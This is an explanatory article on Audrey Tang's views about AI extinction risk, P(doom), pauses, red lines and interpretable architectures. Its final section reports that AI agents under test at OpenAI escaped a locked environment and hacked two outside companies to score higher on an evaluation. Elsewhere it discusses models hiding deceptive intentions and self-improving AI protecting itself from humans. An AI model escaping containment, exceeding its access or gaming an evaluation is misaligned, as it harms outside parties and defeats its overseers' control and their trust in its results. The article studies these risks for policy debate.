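# Audrey Tang on AI extinction risk, pausing development and the power of frontier labs

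## Who Audrey Tang is and why Tang signed the 2023 extinction statement

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese free-software programmer and politician who was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. According to Tang's own biography, Tang left school at 14, helped to revive the programming languages Perl and Haskell, and advised Apple on its voice assistant Siri from 2010 to 2016. Tang also played a leading role in g0v ("gov-zero"), a community of volunteers who build civic software, and helped the Sunflower Movement make decisions online when it occupied Taiwan's legislature in 2014. Tang joined the cabinet in 2016, headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from 2022 and became ambassador in 2024. That year Tang and the economist Glen Weyl published *Plurality*, a book on technology and democracy. Tang began a fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in May 2025,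 according to a University of Oxford podcast (2025), and in December the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Tang had received the Right Livelihood Award.

Tang holds an unusual combination of views on the dangers of AI. Tang signed the best-known public warning that AI could cause human extinction and thinks AI may come to improve itself very fast. But Tang declines to give a numerical estimate of the danger and does not lead with a call to halt development.

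Most of the evidence for these views comes from transcripts that Tang publishes on archive.tw and, while minister, published on the ministry's own site. The transcripts are not verbatim. In autumn 2023 Tang told a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that both sides would edit their transcript for ten days before release; Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published it as *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*. In another ministry transcript, Tang invited James Hairston, also of OpenAI, to remove anything sensitive, including his own questions. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what Tang was willing to put on record, but somewhat weaker evidence of the exact words spoken.

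### Terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Some developers release a model's trained parameters, called open weights, so that others can run and modify the model. Interpretability is the ability to inspect a model's internals and tell why it does what it does.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many high estimates are based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, which then do the same. A fast takeoff, or "foom", would be a jump in capability from this process within days or months. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

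Accelerationists think that faster AI development is good and most attempts to slow it do harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has proposed a selective version, d/acc, which would accelerate defensive, decentralized and democratic technologies. A technology-forcing rule is a law that bans a harmful technology from a set date, so industry must develop a substitute.

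Tang uses the term "plurality" for technology that helps differing communities cooperate, and contrasts it with a single central superintelligence. Its main tool is the alignment assembly, a structured public deliberation, held partly online, that produces shared recommendations on AI or technology policy. Tang often cites one that the ministry held in March 2024, when fake videos of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were promoting investments to Taiwanese users of Facebook and YouTube. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers, chose 447 volunteers who matched the population by gender, education, residence and occupation, and put them in online groups of ten. Each group could advance only proposals that all its members could accept. Three proposals passed the final vote: warning labels on advertisements without a digital signature, platform liability for victims' losses,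 and slower connections for platforms that ignored the rules.

Tang (2026) told an Oxford audience that more than 85 percent of the participants were happy with the bundle, that it became law two months later, and that deepfake investment scams fell by over 94 percent in 2025, a figure Tang credits to official sources. Tang gave a different timeline and a larger effect on Doom Debates, a podcast on AI extinction risk hosted by Liron Shapira, saying that the ministry had a draft law by May, that the whole package passed by July, and that the scam advertisements had disappeared.

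### The statement and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Tang among the "Other Notable Figures" as "Digitalminister.tw and Chair of National Institute of Cyber Security". The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Tang later remembered "around 300" co-signers, but TechNode's *Leading experts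 warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), published a day after the launch, counted more than 370.

The sentence contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy. The center kept it short deliberately. It explained in a preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts common knowledge. The brevity also allowed people to sign who had objected to a more detailed text. Altman signed, although he had criticised an earlier open letter asking for a six-month pause because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

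In the autumn 2023 interview, Tang called the statement "an umbrella" that brought people in but set no course of action, and compared it to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which everyone endorses without knowing how to reach them. Tang looked to the Bletchley Park summit, the British government's AI safety meeting of November 2023, to set that course. A signature reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since people could consistently sign whether they thought it likely, thought it remote but worth insuring against, or refused to estimate it at all.

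### Tang's reasons in 2023

In early explanations, Tang ranked AI against other risks. In an undated conversation, Tang described AI, pandemics and nuclear proliferation as "of similar risk level", with climate "above them all". In the autumn 2023 interview, Tang also ranked AI equal to the other two and "not as acute as climate".

The statement refers to extinction and nuclear war, while Tang's paraphrase refers to "the abuses of AI" and proliferation, risks that arise when the wrong people obtain dangerous technology. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release and warned that future AIs could themselves threaten human existence. Tang did not dismiss that possibility. Tang told the OpenAI researcher that the ministry openly discussed P(doom), extinction risk and restricting chip supplies, and rejected the idea that AI is merely a tool, since social media ranking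 algorithms already harm people with nobody "at the reins". But Tang put more emphasis on other harms. Tang found the Bletchley summit "quite narrowly focused" on extinction and mass-casualty misuse, and wanted it to measure slow social harms as well.

Tang's second reason concerned who should reduce the risk. Speaking as "one of the earlier signatories", Tang said that the signatories agreed on reducing it "not by a handful of experts" but together with the public, through democratic evaluation. Nothing in the 22-word statement supports that reading, and the center's press release emphasized expertise, with a headline about "Top AI Scientists" and a list of their prizes and citation counts. The political programme was Tang's addition, which any signatory was free to make.

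That programme appeared in print three weeks after the statement, in Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. The article starts with a hearing in the US Congress at which Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, usually opponents, both asked for a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, but neither mentioned the public. It proposes a global assembly of citizens chosen by lot, which would agree on the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies turned these into policy. The United Nations would commission the process. The article cites as precedents close to 600 deliberations by lot that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had documented over twenty years, including the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion that led to referendums.

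The article does not use the word "extinction", and the assembly it proposes would not fully address that risk. Citizens chosen by lot can decide which risks a society should accept and who should bear them, but they cannot find out whether a particular model is dangerous. Landemore and her colleagues also left open who would design and govern the assembly. Tang's reply at the time was that the public could also help detect harms. In the interview with OpenAI's researcher, Tang pointed to Taiwanese schoolchildren and activists who measure air and water pollution, and to the 1922 hotline, which anyone could call to report new information about the epidemic. These examples are persuasive for harms that people can feel or measure where they live, but the public cannot detect a dangerous capability inside a lab's unreleased model.

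Tang also proposed using the signature to bargain with Meta. Tang discussed the company with two campaigners on technology's social effects in the summer of 2023, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published the transcript as *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*. Meta had just released Llama 2, a model with open weights. Tang suggested that signatories of the extinction statement publicly praise Llama 2's low-cost methods of alignment, or making a model behave as people intend. In return, Meta would describe its work as part of a "race to safety" and stop calling the risks overblown. Harris doubted that Meta would agree.

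### The account of January 2026

On Doom Debates in January 2026, Shapira asked why Tang had been so eager to sign the extinction statement. Tang began with SARS, which had hit Taiwan hard in 2003, and said incorrectly that it had killed proportionally more people there than in any other country. Singapore's death rate was higher. In the years that followed, Taiwan debated masks, vaccines and contact tracing before it needed them, and it reported only seven deaths from COVID in 2020. In an interview on archive.tw in March 2023, shortly before the statement, Tang had credited digitalization instead, contrasting the paper health cards of the SARS years with the chip cards of 2020. The two explanations are compatible, but the one from 2026 better suits an argument about public deliberation.

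In this account, Tang signed to make public how little is known about AI risk. Tang argued that the risks of pandemics and nuclear war are understood, whereas the world knows "almost nothing about the actual shape of AI risks". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ranking, because judging AI to be about as risky as a pandemic and less acute than climate change requires some knowledge of its risks. Tang has not explained the change. A charitable reading is that the ranking was about how much attention each problem deserved.

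People are ignorant of many things that do not matter, so ignorance alone does not make something a global priority. The argument also depends on the premise that the unknown thing is growing more powerful, which Tang accepts. The first task, then, is to find out more. When Shapira asked whether Tang still stood by the statement, Tang replied that "'mitigating' starts with 'measuring'".

Tang had raised this theme before, explaining Taiwan's AI evaluation centre with the image of people crossing a frozen river without knowing where the ice is weak. In 2023 Raskin had raised the difficulty that scoreboards catch acute harms traceable to a company, and so push companies towards harms that are slow and hard to attribute. Tang agreed that no institution was in charge of these slower harms and wanted the public to help detect them.

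The comparison with pandemics also has a limit. SARS was a smaller disaster that people in Taiwan survived and learned from before a larger one. Some AI harms also appear on a small scale first, as the scam advertisements did. But if the worst harm came without a smaller precursor, people using Taiwan's method would have no earlier disaster to learn from.

### Why prevention must pay dividends

Tang told Shapira that the statement had already achieved its aim, because AI risk had become a global priority, and that the remaining obstacle was political. Tang asked Shapira to imagine someone who campaigned for reinforced cockpit doors before 11 September 2001. The doors might cost millions or even billions, and each year the campaigner could report only that "nothing happens". Voters and officials tire of paying, and spending shrinks.

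Tang's remedy is to choose safety work that also brings benefits people notice, such as lower polarization, easier coordination against other threats, and economic policy that does not reverse with each change of ideology. Extinction risk would then fall "as a side effect". In a later talk, Tang said that averting extinction is still an aim, but "we do not make that the main bill".

This is largely right as a description of politics, though Taiwan's own history complicates it. By Tang's account, the country kept discussing epidemics through the long gap between SARS and COVID, even though success then also meant that nothing happened. People who remember a disaster will keep supporting efforts to prevent the next one. There has been no comparable AI disaster to remember, so Tang's point is stronger for AI than for disease.

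The next step in Tang's argument is weak, because a government that picks safety work for its visible benefits will tend to pick work on harms that voters can already see, which may not be the work that lowers the risk of extinction. Tang's best evidence, the fall in scam advertisements, is about fraud. Tang connects the two by arguing that a society practised in reaching agreement can act faster against any threat. That is plausible for dangers that build up over years in public view, but much less plausible if the decisive events happen inside a frontier lab over a few weeks.

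### The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

Two other open letters asked for the kind of action that the extinction statement left out. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, called on all labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The condition of public support is close to what Tang has asked for since 2023.

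No available evidence shows whether Tang signed either letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists dozens of signatories of the superintelligence statement but not Tang, though more than 134,000 people have signed. The pause letter has nearly 32,000 signatures. Even finding Tang's name on an early copy of that letter would prove little, because the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names.

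Tang's own words weakly suggest that Tang did not sign the pause letter. Tang tends to mention signing such statements. Tang has brought up the extinction statement repeatedly and, in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, told the researcher Mario Fritz about having just signed a statement on openness alongside Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. But when the OpenAI researcher asked directly in autumn 2023 about a pause, Tang didn't mention signing the letter and referred to those who wanted a pause as "they". Tang described them sympathetically, saying that their demand came from anger at how little the labs were investing in safety compared with capability, and that it would lose its force if the labs closed that gap.

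## The January 2026 debate on the probability of catastrophe

Tang set out these views at greatest length in a conversation on Doom Debates, recorded at the end of 2025. The show's host, Shapira, follows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would by default kill everyone. Shapira puts P(doom), the probability of catastrophe, between 10 and 90 percent, and considers a guest's own estimate the most important thing to ask about on the show. Tang answered "NaN" ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result.

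### Capability divided by visibility

Tang began by defining risk as capability divided by visibility. Capability is rising fast, but visibility is close to zero for the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. This is because researchers can measure some of its internals but cannot reliably interpret them. Tang said the calculation does not converge without a usable denominator, and therefore gave a range of 0 to 100 percent for the probability of catastrophe, calling its 50 percent midpoint "cosmetic".

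Taken literally, the formula implies that a capable, opaque system is enormously risky, which is a more alarming answer than Tang's. When a positive number is divided by a shrinking denominator, the result keeps growing. A computer that divides one by zero returns infinity, and it returns NaN only for zero divided by zero.

The formula also conflates a system's danger with people's knowledge of it. If engineers looked inside a model and found it planning to deceive them, visibility would rise, but so would their estimate of the danger. Greater visibility lowers the risk only if people act on what they see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it, which is close to Tang's idea. But the survey calls the assumption that understanding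 makes systems safer largely untested. It also describes a case in which researchers detected hidden deceptive behaviour from a model's internal activity after standard tests had missed it, so visibility is low but not zero.

Tang also put the point in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability and adjusts it by the likelihood, a measure of how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Tang said that for AI the likelihood is "broken" and looks like a flat line. But a flat likelihood leaves the prior unchanged, so someone who started at 5 percent is still at 5 percent.

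### One in a million

Shapira asked Tang to consider someone who puts P(doom) below one in a million. Tang would not call that person wrong, and compared the question to a coin flipped into outer space that nobody alive today will see land. Shapira thought the coin was an even easier case to judge, because anyone who gave heads a one-in-a-million chance would obviously be mistaken. An extreme probability requires strong knowledge, which Tang assumes nobody has.

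Shapira is right about this. If every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible, the chance that the true value lies below one in a million is itself one in a million. Tang could refuse to weight the values at all, and some philosophers defend unweighted ranges. But no finite amount of evidence can narrow an unweighted range that starts at 0 to 100 percent, because some starting probability in it will always be extreme enough to outweigh the evidence. Tang can hardly mean such a range literally, because Tang expects better interpretability to narrow it.

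However, Shapira's argument does not establish that the probability is at least 10 percent. Ignorance rules out one in a million, but it is compatible with 3 percent, which is roughly the probability if a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong and each has a 50 percent chance. Someone who thinks there are many separate routes to disaster will get a much higher figure. Choosing between these assumptions requires arguments about AI itself.

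Shapira then asked about nuclear war. Tang put the chance that nuclear weapons halve the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, and said this risk is easier to interpret because somebody has to launch the missile. Shapira found it "kind of crazy" that Tang would say this and yet not say that AI doom is above 1 percent. Knowing the mechanism helps less than Tang suggests, because there is no record of such nuclear wars from which to calculate a rate. Tang added that some of the nuclear risk could come from a race for AI supremacy. P(doom) covers any comparable catastrophe that AI causes, including a nuclear war, so Tang's range for AI cannot start at zero.

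### What a wide range leaves open

An example shows how much the width of the range matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability, p. The precaution saves 500p on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. The table compares a cheap precaution with a costly one for someone who considers every value of p equally likely.

| | Cheap precaution | Costly precaution |
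|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 300 |
| Worth buying if p exceeds | 2% | 60% |
| Average net gain from buying now | 240 | −50 |
| Extra gain from learning p exactly before deciding | 0.1 | 40 |

The cheap precaution is clearly worth buying and the costly one is not, even though the range of 0 to 100 percent includes both thresholds. Someone certain that p is 50 percent would make the same two choices. A larger loss would lower both thresholds, and many people would consider extinction a far larger loss.

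The width of the range matters only in the last row. There, it is a reason to investigate before making a demanding commitment, which is the best argument for Tang's emphasis on measurement, but it gives almost no reason to delay an easy precaution. The investigation also has to finish before the catastrophe happens, and Tang declined to estimate that date as well.

Late in the conversation, Shapira guessed that Tang's real P(doom) was about 10 percent, because Tang would not lead with an off-switch for AI. Tang rejected the guess and said people would coordinate once they could see whether the risk was nearer 10 or 90 percent.

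### Doom as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Another reason Tang doesn't publish a number is that doomerism is, in Tang's word, a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. If everyone feels doomed and stops trying to improve the situation, it gets worse. Tang particularly dislikes people converging on a midpoint while the uncertainty is still so wide.

Shapira found this "a little too conveniently clever", since fear can also make people fight the danger and so reduce it. Tang largely conceded the point, comparing fear to caffeine, which has an ideal dose. Tang thought Taiwan was about as aware as it should be of dangers such as AI persuasion, and that places where people dismiss AI as just a machine were not aware enough. They still disagree about how much fear is useful, and Tang's own history supports Shapira's view, because Tang signed a public warning about extinction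 and believes it helped make AI risk a global priority.

### What Tang grants

Tang agreed with Shapira on most questions about what AI could do. Shapira described someone leaving a model, "Claude 8", alone for a week, during which it designs its successors up to "Claude 90". Tang found such recursive self-improvement plausible and said that civilization has long improved itself in the same way. Tang accepted that minds far above the human level are possible and that a city block of computers could soon surpass all of today's humans combined. Tang also agreed that the right program could, if instructed, design tiny self-reproducing machines able to consume the living world.

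Tang also offered a shorter doom story, in which an AI helps its makers find a chemical that overheats the atmosphere while they hide in space. Tang uses the term "foomer bloomer" for someone who expects a fast takeoff but believes that humanity can flourish through it.

Tang and Shapira disagree about what happens next. Tang said "there will be a foom", but expects small, local failures first, which societies can learn from as Taiwan learned from SARS. Shapira expects too few attempts for societies to learn this way. Tang's forecast of how AI will fail is fairly confident, given that Tang also says almost nothing is known about the shape of the risk.

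They also disagree about what people will ask a very capable system to do. Tang thinks developers are far more likely to ask for defences, such as software that carries a proof that nobody can hack it, and asked why anyone at Anthropic would press the launch button. This argument responds to the fear that developers will choose badly, although in Tang's own story about the atmosphere the makers do choose attack. It does not address Shapira's main fear, that the system will pursue ends nobody chose. Tang takes that possibility seriously elsewhere in the conversation, calling transformers "wooden Trojan horses" that might be hiding their intentions. Developers who cannot see what a system intends cannot be sure it will pursue the ends they chose.

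Shapira cited a forecast of about 2032 for human-level AI and doubted that societies could reform themselves in seven years. Shapira complained that five years after COVID, the United States had still not committed to deliberately infecting volunteers in trials to speed up vaccines in the next pandemic. Tang replied that Taiwan started preparing immediately after SARS without knowing when the next epidemic would come, and that the main obstacle elsewhere is polarization. Taiwan's example is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't show that the work will be finished in time.

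Shapira then asked how Tang would feel if the takeoff were certain to come in six months. Tang recalled a childhood heart condition. Doctors gave Tang a 50 percent chance of surviving until surgery, which happened at age twelve, and Tang made a habit of recording each day's learning before going to sleep. Tang said the nearness of death can make people less selfish, but admitted that in a polarized society the same news might produce more rage. The story also suggests that such figures are not merely cosmetic, since a rough 50 percent changed how Tang lived.

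### Crops, farmers and the plane

Shapira pictured AI as a plane taking off with humanity clinging to the outside. Tang wanted humanity inside the plane, and borrowed an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that crops domesticated people. Farmers act thousands of times faster than rice grows and could bulldoze the field at any moment, but they tend it because their lives have come to depend on it. Tang suggested that a much faster AI might likewise tend human society.

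Shapira objected that apples have lost a great deal through their success. Modern apples are very different from their wild ancestors, and a later civilization might print apples cell by cell, without seeds or trees. On this view, apples are already "being shaken off". Tang agreed that anyone who optimizes for a single measure, such as taste, will sacrifice everything else about the apple, and concluded that AI should aim for "good enough" on many measures at once. Shapira thought at least some companies would probably sell systems that simply maximize a target. Tang said social media algorithms already do this.

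A deeper problem with the analogy is that farmers keep crops because they need to eat, and they clear away most of the other plants that grew on the land. Tang's companion example has the same problem, since wolves that could not follow a human gaze did not become dogs. On these terms, humans would be safe only while a superintelligence needed them, or if its makers had built it to care about them regardless.

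### Care as a method of alignment

Tang's proposal for the second option is the 6-Pack of Care, a research project with Caroline Green at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. A comic on its website gives the six principles: listen to people, keep promises, check the process, check the results, make outcomes as win-win as possible, and keep things as local as possible. Tang applies them to a world of many interacting AI agents. If four members of a family each plan a holiday with a flattering personal assistant, they may quarrel and take separate trips. An assistant trained on the win-win principle would coach the whole family. For larger communities, Tang imagines many small local systems, which Tang calls *kami* after the guardian spirits of Japanese tradition.

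Yudkowsky's best-known ideal for alignment, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer, and then act on the answer. Tang prefers a "coherent blended volition", a slower but more continuous process in which communities do the blending themselves. Tang argued that if simulated humans deliberated for billions of subjective years in five minutes of real time, actual people would probably find the result alien because they had taken no part in reaching it. Shapira had no strong preference between the two, provided there was time for either.

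Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the extinction statement, has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Tang welcomed the shift towards care but thought the metaphor misleading, because an AI is not built like a mammal and a mother and child live at fairly similar speeds. Tang prefers the metaphor of a gardener, who has to work at the pace of the plants.

An AI gardener that waits for its garden will fall behind one that does not, so competition would put pressure on this restraint. People also could not confirm that an AI really cared without some way of looking inside it. Tang proposes a different kind of model to address this second problem.

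### The glass horse

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Tang called the result "a blur of what causes what". Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read words in order and carry forward a fixed-size memory called the state. Tang considers these networks "quite interpretable" and wants "bounded, inspectable state" to be a condition of deployment. Tang's example of a modern successor was power retention, from the company Manifest AI. An account named audreyt, apparently Tang's own, offers *Brumby 14B Base GGUF*, a compressed version of the company's 14-billion-parameter model that people can run themselves.

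Earlier research gives Tang some support. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s researchers extracted simple state machines that described how recurrent networks worked, and that by 2016 others had found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But those networks were far less capable than today's models, and may have been easier to understand because they were simpler.

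A direct comparison was less favourable. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several designs to recall paired symbols. For instance, after "A 2 C 3 F 9", the prompt "C" should produce "3". The researchers corrupted the key, the first "C" in this example, which cut the largest transformer's confidence in the right answer from 100 percent to about 5 percent. They then restored the model's internal activity at one position at a time. Restoring it at the "3" returned the confidence to 100 percent, which showed that the transformer had stored the pair there as a distinct intermediate step.

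The same repair did almost nothing for Mamba, a modern recurrent design, which seemed to do everything in a single layer at the final prompt. The researchers had to intervene inside that layer to find that a small component called a short convolution was making the association. They were able to study the recurrent model, but the transformer was easier to interpret in this test.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined hybrids that combine standard attention with a recurrent variant called linear attention. It found that the recurrent part helps decide what the model looks up, and that larger models spread this work over several blocks, which makes them harder to inspect. Most tools for inspecting models were built for transformers, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted some of them to recurrent designs "with varying success". They also note that earlier work on transformers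 has not addressed how recurrent models store and update information. Researchers are still building basic tools, such as *WriteSAE* (2026), which adapts a standard feature-finding tool to recurrent state.

Tang's stated reason for favouring power retention was that its memory and electricity use grow only in proportion to the length of the text. In the company's paper *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) defend the closely related power attention on its efficiency and performance with long texts. They argue that such texts need a large state, and their method enlarges it about 32 times at its lowest setting and 700 times at the next, for a typical component size.

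The recurrent model's state is bounded, as Tang wants, but the model adds each new word's contribution to the same grid of numbers, while a transformer keeps a separate entry for every earlier word. Combining the contributions could make the recurrent model's outputs harder to trace back to their sources.

Current research does not support the claim that recurrent or power retention models are easier to interpret at useful scale, but it does not rule that out. Developers might also get a glass horse without giving up attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers with most of their internal connections removed, a design that Barez and colleagues count among the promising attempts to make models legible from the start.

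### The wager on attention

Tang told Shapira there was an "around fifty-fifty chance" of building state-of-the-art models without transformer attention within two years, and cited a public bet that the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle made in 2022. The bet falls due on 1 January 2027, only about a year after Tang spoke. The proposition, as reproduced on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle bet for it and Rush against it.

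Rush was already pessimistic on the CS224U podcast in 2022, saying "I think I'm going to lose this bet". Training very large models takes years of planning, which discourages risky changes. Chipmakers may also entrench the transformer further by building it into their hardware.

The market put Frankle's side at 56 percent in August 2025, close to Tang's figure, and Manifold had it at 64 percent by April 2026. Nineteen forecasters on Metaculus put it at 98 percent on a nearly identical question in November 2025. Part of the gap may come from the word "Transformer-like", since the bettors never settled how to treat hybrids. With less than a month to go, Rush's side looks likely to lose. Either result would be weak evidence about Tang's hope, because the bet concerns performance and a new architecture that won could be just as opaque.

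The wager matters because Tang thought that failing to switch could doom humanity. At the end of the conversation, Tang granted that humanity might know of better architectures and still refuse to change planes. If the old plane then had no room for people, Tang said, "we're certainly doomed". Tang did not know how likely this was. But if doom is certain in that case, P(doom) must be at least as high as the probability of that case. Anyone who accepts Tang's premise and gives that case a one-in-five chance is committed to a P(doom) of at least 20 percent.

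## Proposals to pause, slow down or draw red lines

Tang usually compares the question of whether to slow AI down to driving a car. In an interview of 3 March 2025 on SayIt (2025), the public archive at archive.tw, Tang advised against both pressing the accelerator and hitting the brakes, and wanted to "make the steering wheel more responsive". Tang used social media to illustrate the problem. Ranking algorithms began to split people's feeds apart around 2015, and by Tang's count societies took almost ten years to respond with measures such as Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. With more responsive steering, people would notice a harm, quickly gather opinions from all sides, and put measures into effect that everyone can accept. One of Tang's examples of this process was an online consultation in California, then two weeks old, on rebuilding after the wildfires.

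Tang has kept using the steering metaphor. In an undated transcript, Tang said that a car with only gas and a brake isn't going anywhere, except perhaps off a cliff. In 2026, Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* still described Tang's work as building "a bigger steering wheel for AI".

But Tang said in the 2025 interview that without the ability to steer, "it's better not to rush ahead". Tang applied the same condition to recursive self-improvement, where one danger is that a generation of self-trained AI starts to protect itself and sees humans as competitors. If researchers still cannot rule this out by 2040, Tang said, "it might be better not to develop in this direction". The steering-wheel position has therefore included a conditional case for stopping since at least 2025, though Tang did not say who would judge whether the condition had been met.

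### The off switch

On Doom Debates in January 2026, Shapira asked for Tang's view of his own favourite policy, an off button built into AI chips that a few of the most powerful AI countries could vote to use if development went badly wrong. Tang compared this to proposing a stop button for all the world's refrigerators, in case the news got worse, when scientists knew the ozone layer was thinning but not how fast, or how far the refrigerant Freon was to blame. Tang called this "a defensible policy position, but it's not a probable policy position", because no civilization gives up refrigeration once it has it.

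Tang's objection to the button is that countries would not agree to it, a judgement that could change with events. Tang did not argue that the button would do harm or fail to work.

The comparison also makes Shapira's proposal look more drastic than it is. Shapira wanted countries to have the ability to stop and hoped they would never use it, while Tang's reply was aimed at people who "lead with" stopping. The comparison does fit the proposal in one way, because a switch inside the chips could shut down AI services that people already rely on, as well as the training of new models, and those people would resist. A pause on training alone would leave existing services running.

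### Small red lines as practice

When Shapira first raised the idea of a pause, Tang mentioned having signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The campaign began in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories, who urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not endorse any particular red line but gives examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that persuade better than human experts from manipulating large populations. Persuasion was the danger Tang stressed to Shapira.

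Signing the call does not commit anyone to a pause, and the signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as the campaign group PauseAI. But signing commits Tang to more than the 2023 extinction statement did, because the call is for enforceable bans by a set date.

Tang told Shapira that societies should start with "thinner, smaller, more local red lines", as practice for the "pandemic-sized" ones that treaties will need. The model is Taiwan's law on scam advertisements, which holds platforms accountable without censoring speech.

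This practice would help with only part of the task. Taiwan can enforce its law because Facebook and YouTube sell advertising there and anyone can check whether the fake videos are gone. A treaty on dangerous AI would require rival states to inspect each other's data centres, and regulating advertisements gives them no experience of that.

### The ozone analogy and the Montreal Protocol

As an alternative to the off switch, Tang proposes measuring the damage better, investing in substitutes, and then banning the harmful product from a set date. For AI, the substitute would be a model whose workings people can inspect.

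Tang put the last two steps in different orders in the same conversation. When discussing social media feeds, Tang said that countries agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, before there was an off-the-shelf replacement for Freon, and that a technology-forcing rule brought about the replacement. This is a reason to legislate now. But when discussing the off switch, Tang said that a ban makes sense once measurement and alternatives are in place, which is a reason to wait.

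Tang also hinted at a way to reconcile them by saying that policymakers need to know that an inspectable model exists, even if it is not yet commercially available. On this reading, researchers first show that a substitute is possible, and policymakers then use the law to bring it to market.

The history of the treaty supports that reading. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of chemicals that includes Freon, could destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, studied possible substitutes in the 1970s but cut the research back around 1980, when regulation looked less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Governments created that market by signing the protocol in September 1987.

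The same history counts against waiting for better measurements. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the 1987 treaty before anyone had settled what caused it. Researchers announced the decisive aircraft measurements about two weeks later. The treaty only froze the use of CFCs and then halved it by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. A similar approach to AI would mean setting early, partial limits without waiting for a better architecture.

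The history of CFC regulation also gives some support to Tang's local red lines. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC aerosol sprays years before the Montreal Protocol, while the case against them was still largely theoretical.

Chemists could test whether a new refrigerant harmed ozone, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is interpretable enough, which would make AI regulators' job harder in that respect. Without such a test, lawmakers cannot specify the substitute they want, so they cannot force industry to develop it. There is also little evidence so far that Tang's preferred architectures are easier to inspect.

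Shapira objected to the analogy because he thought experts on the ozone layer would have put the danger decades away, whereas many AI experts speak of five years or less. Tang accepted that the timelines are shorter but said this "does not change the policy trade-off", because an inspectable alternative has to come first.

This reply is weak. Rich countries phased out CFCs just over eight years after signing the Montreal Protocol. At the same speed, an AI treaty signed on the day of the debate would have taken effect in 2034, but Shapira cited a forecast of human-level AI in about 2032. A shorter timeline makes it less likely that a substitute will be ready and makes a fallback more useful. Tang could have replied that an off switch would also be slow, since the chips already in data centres do not have one and governments would need to agree on who controls it.

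### Pacing the Frontier

Six months later, people inside the labs were asking for something similar. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

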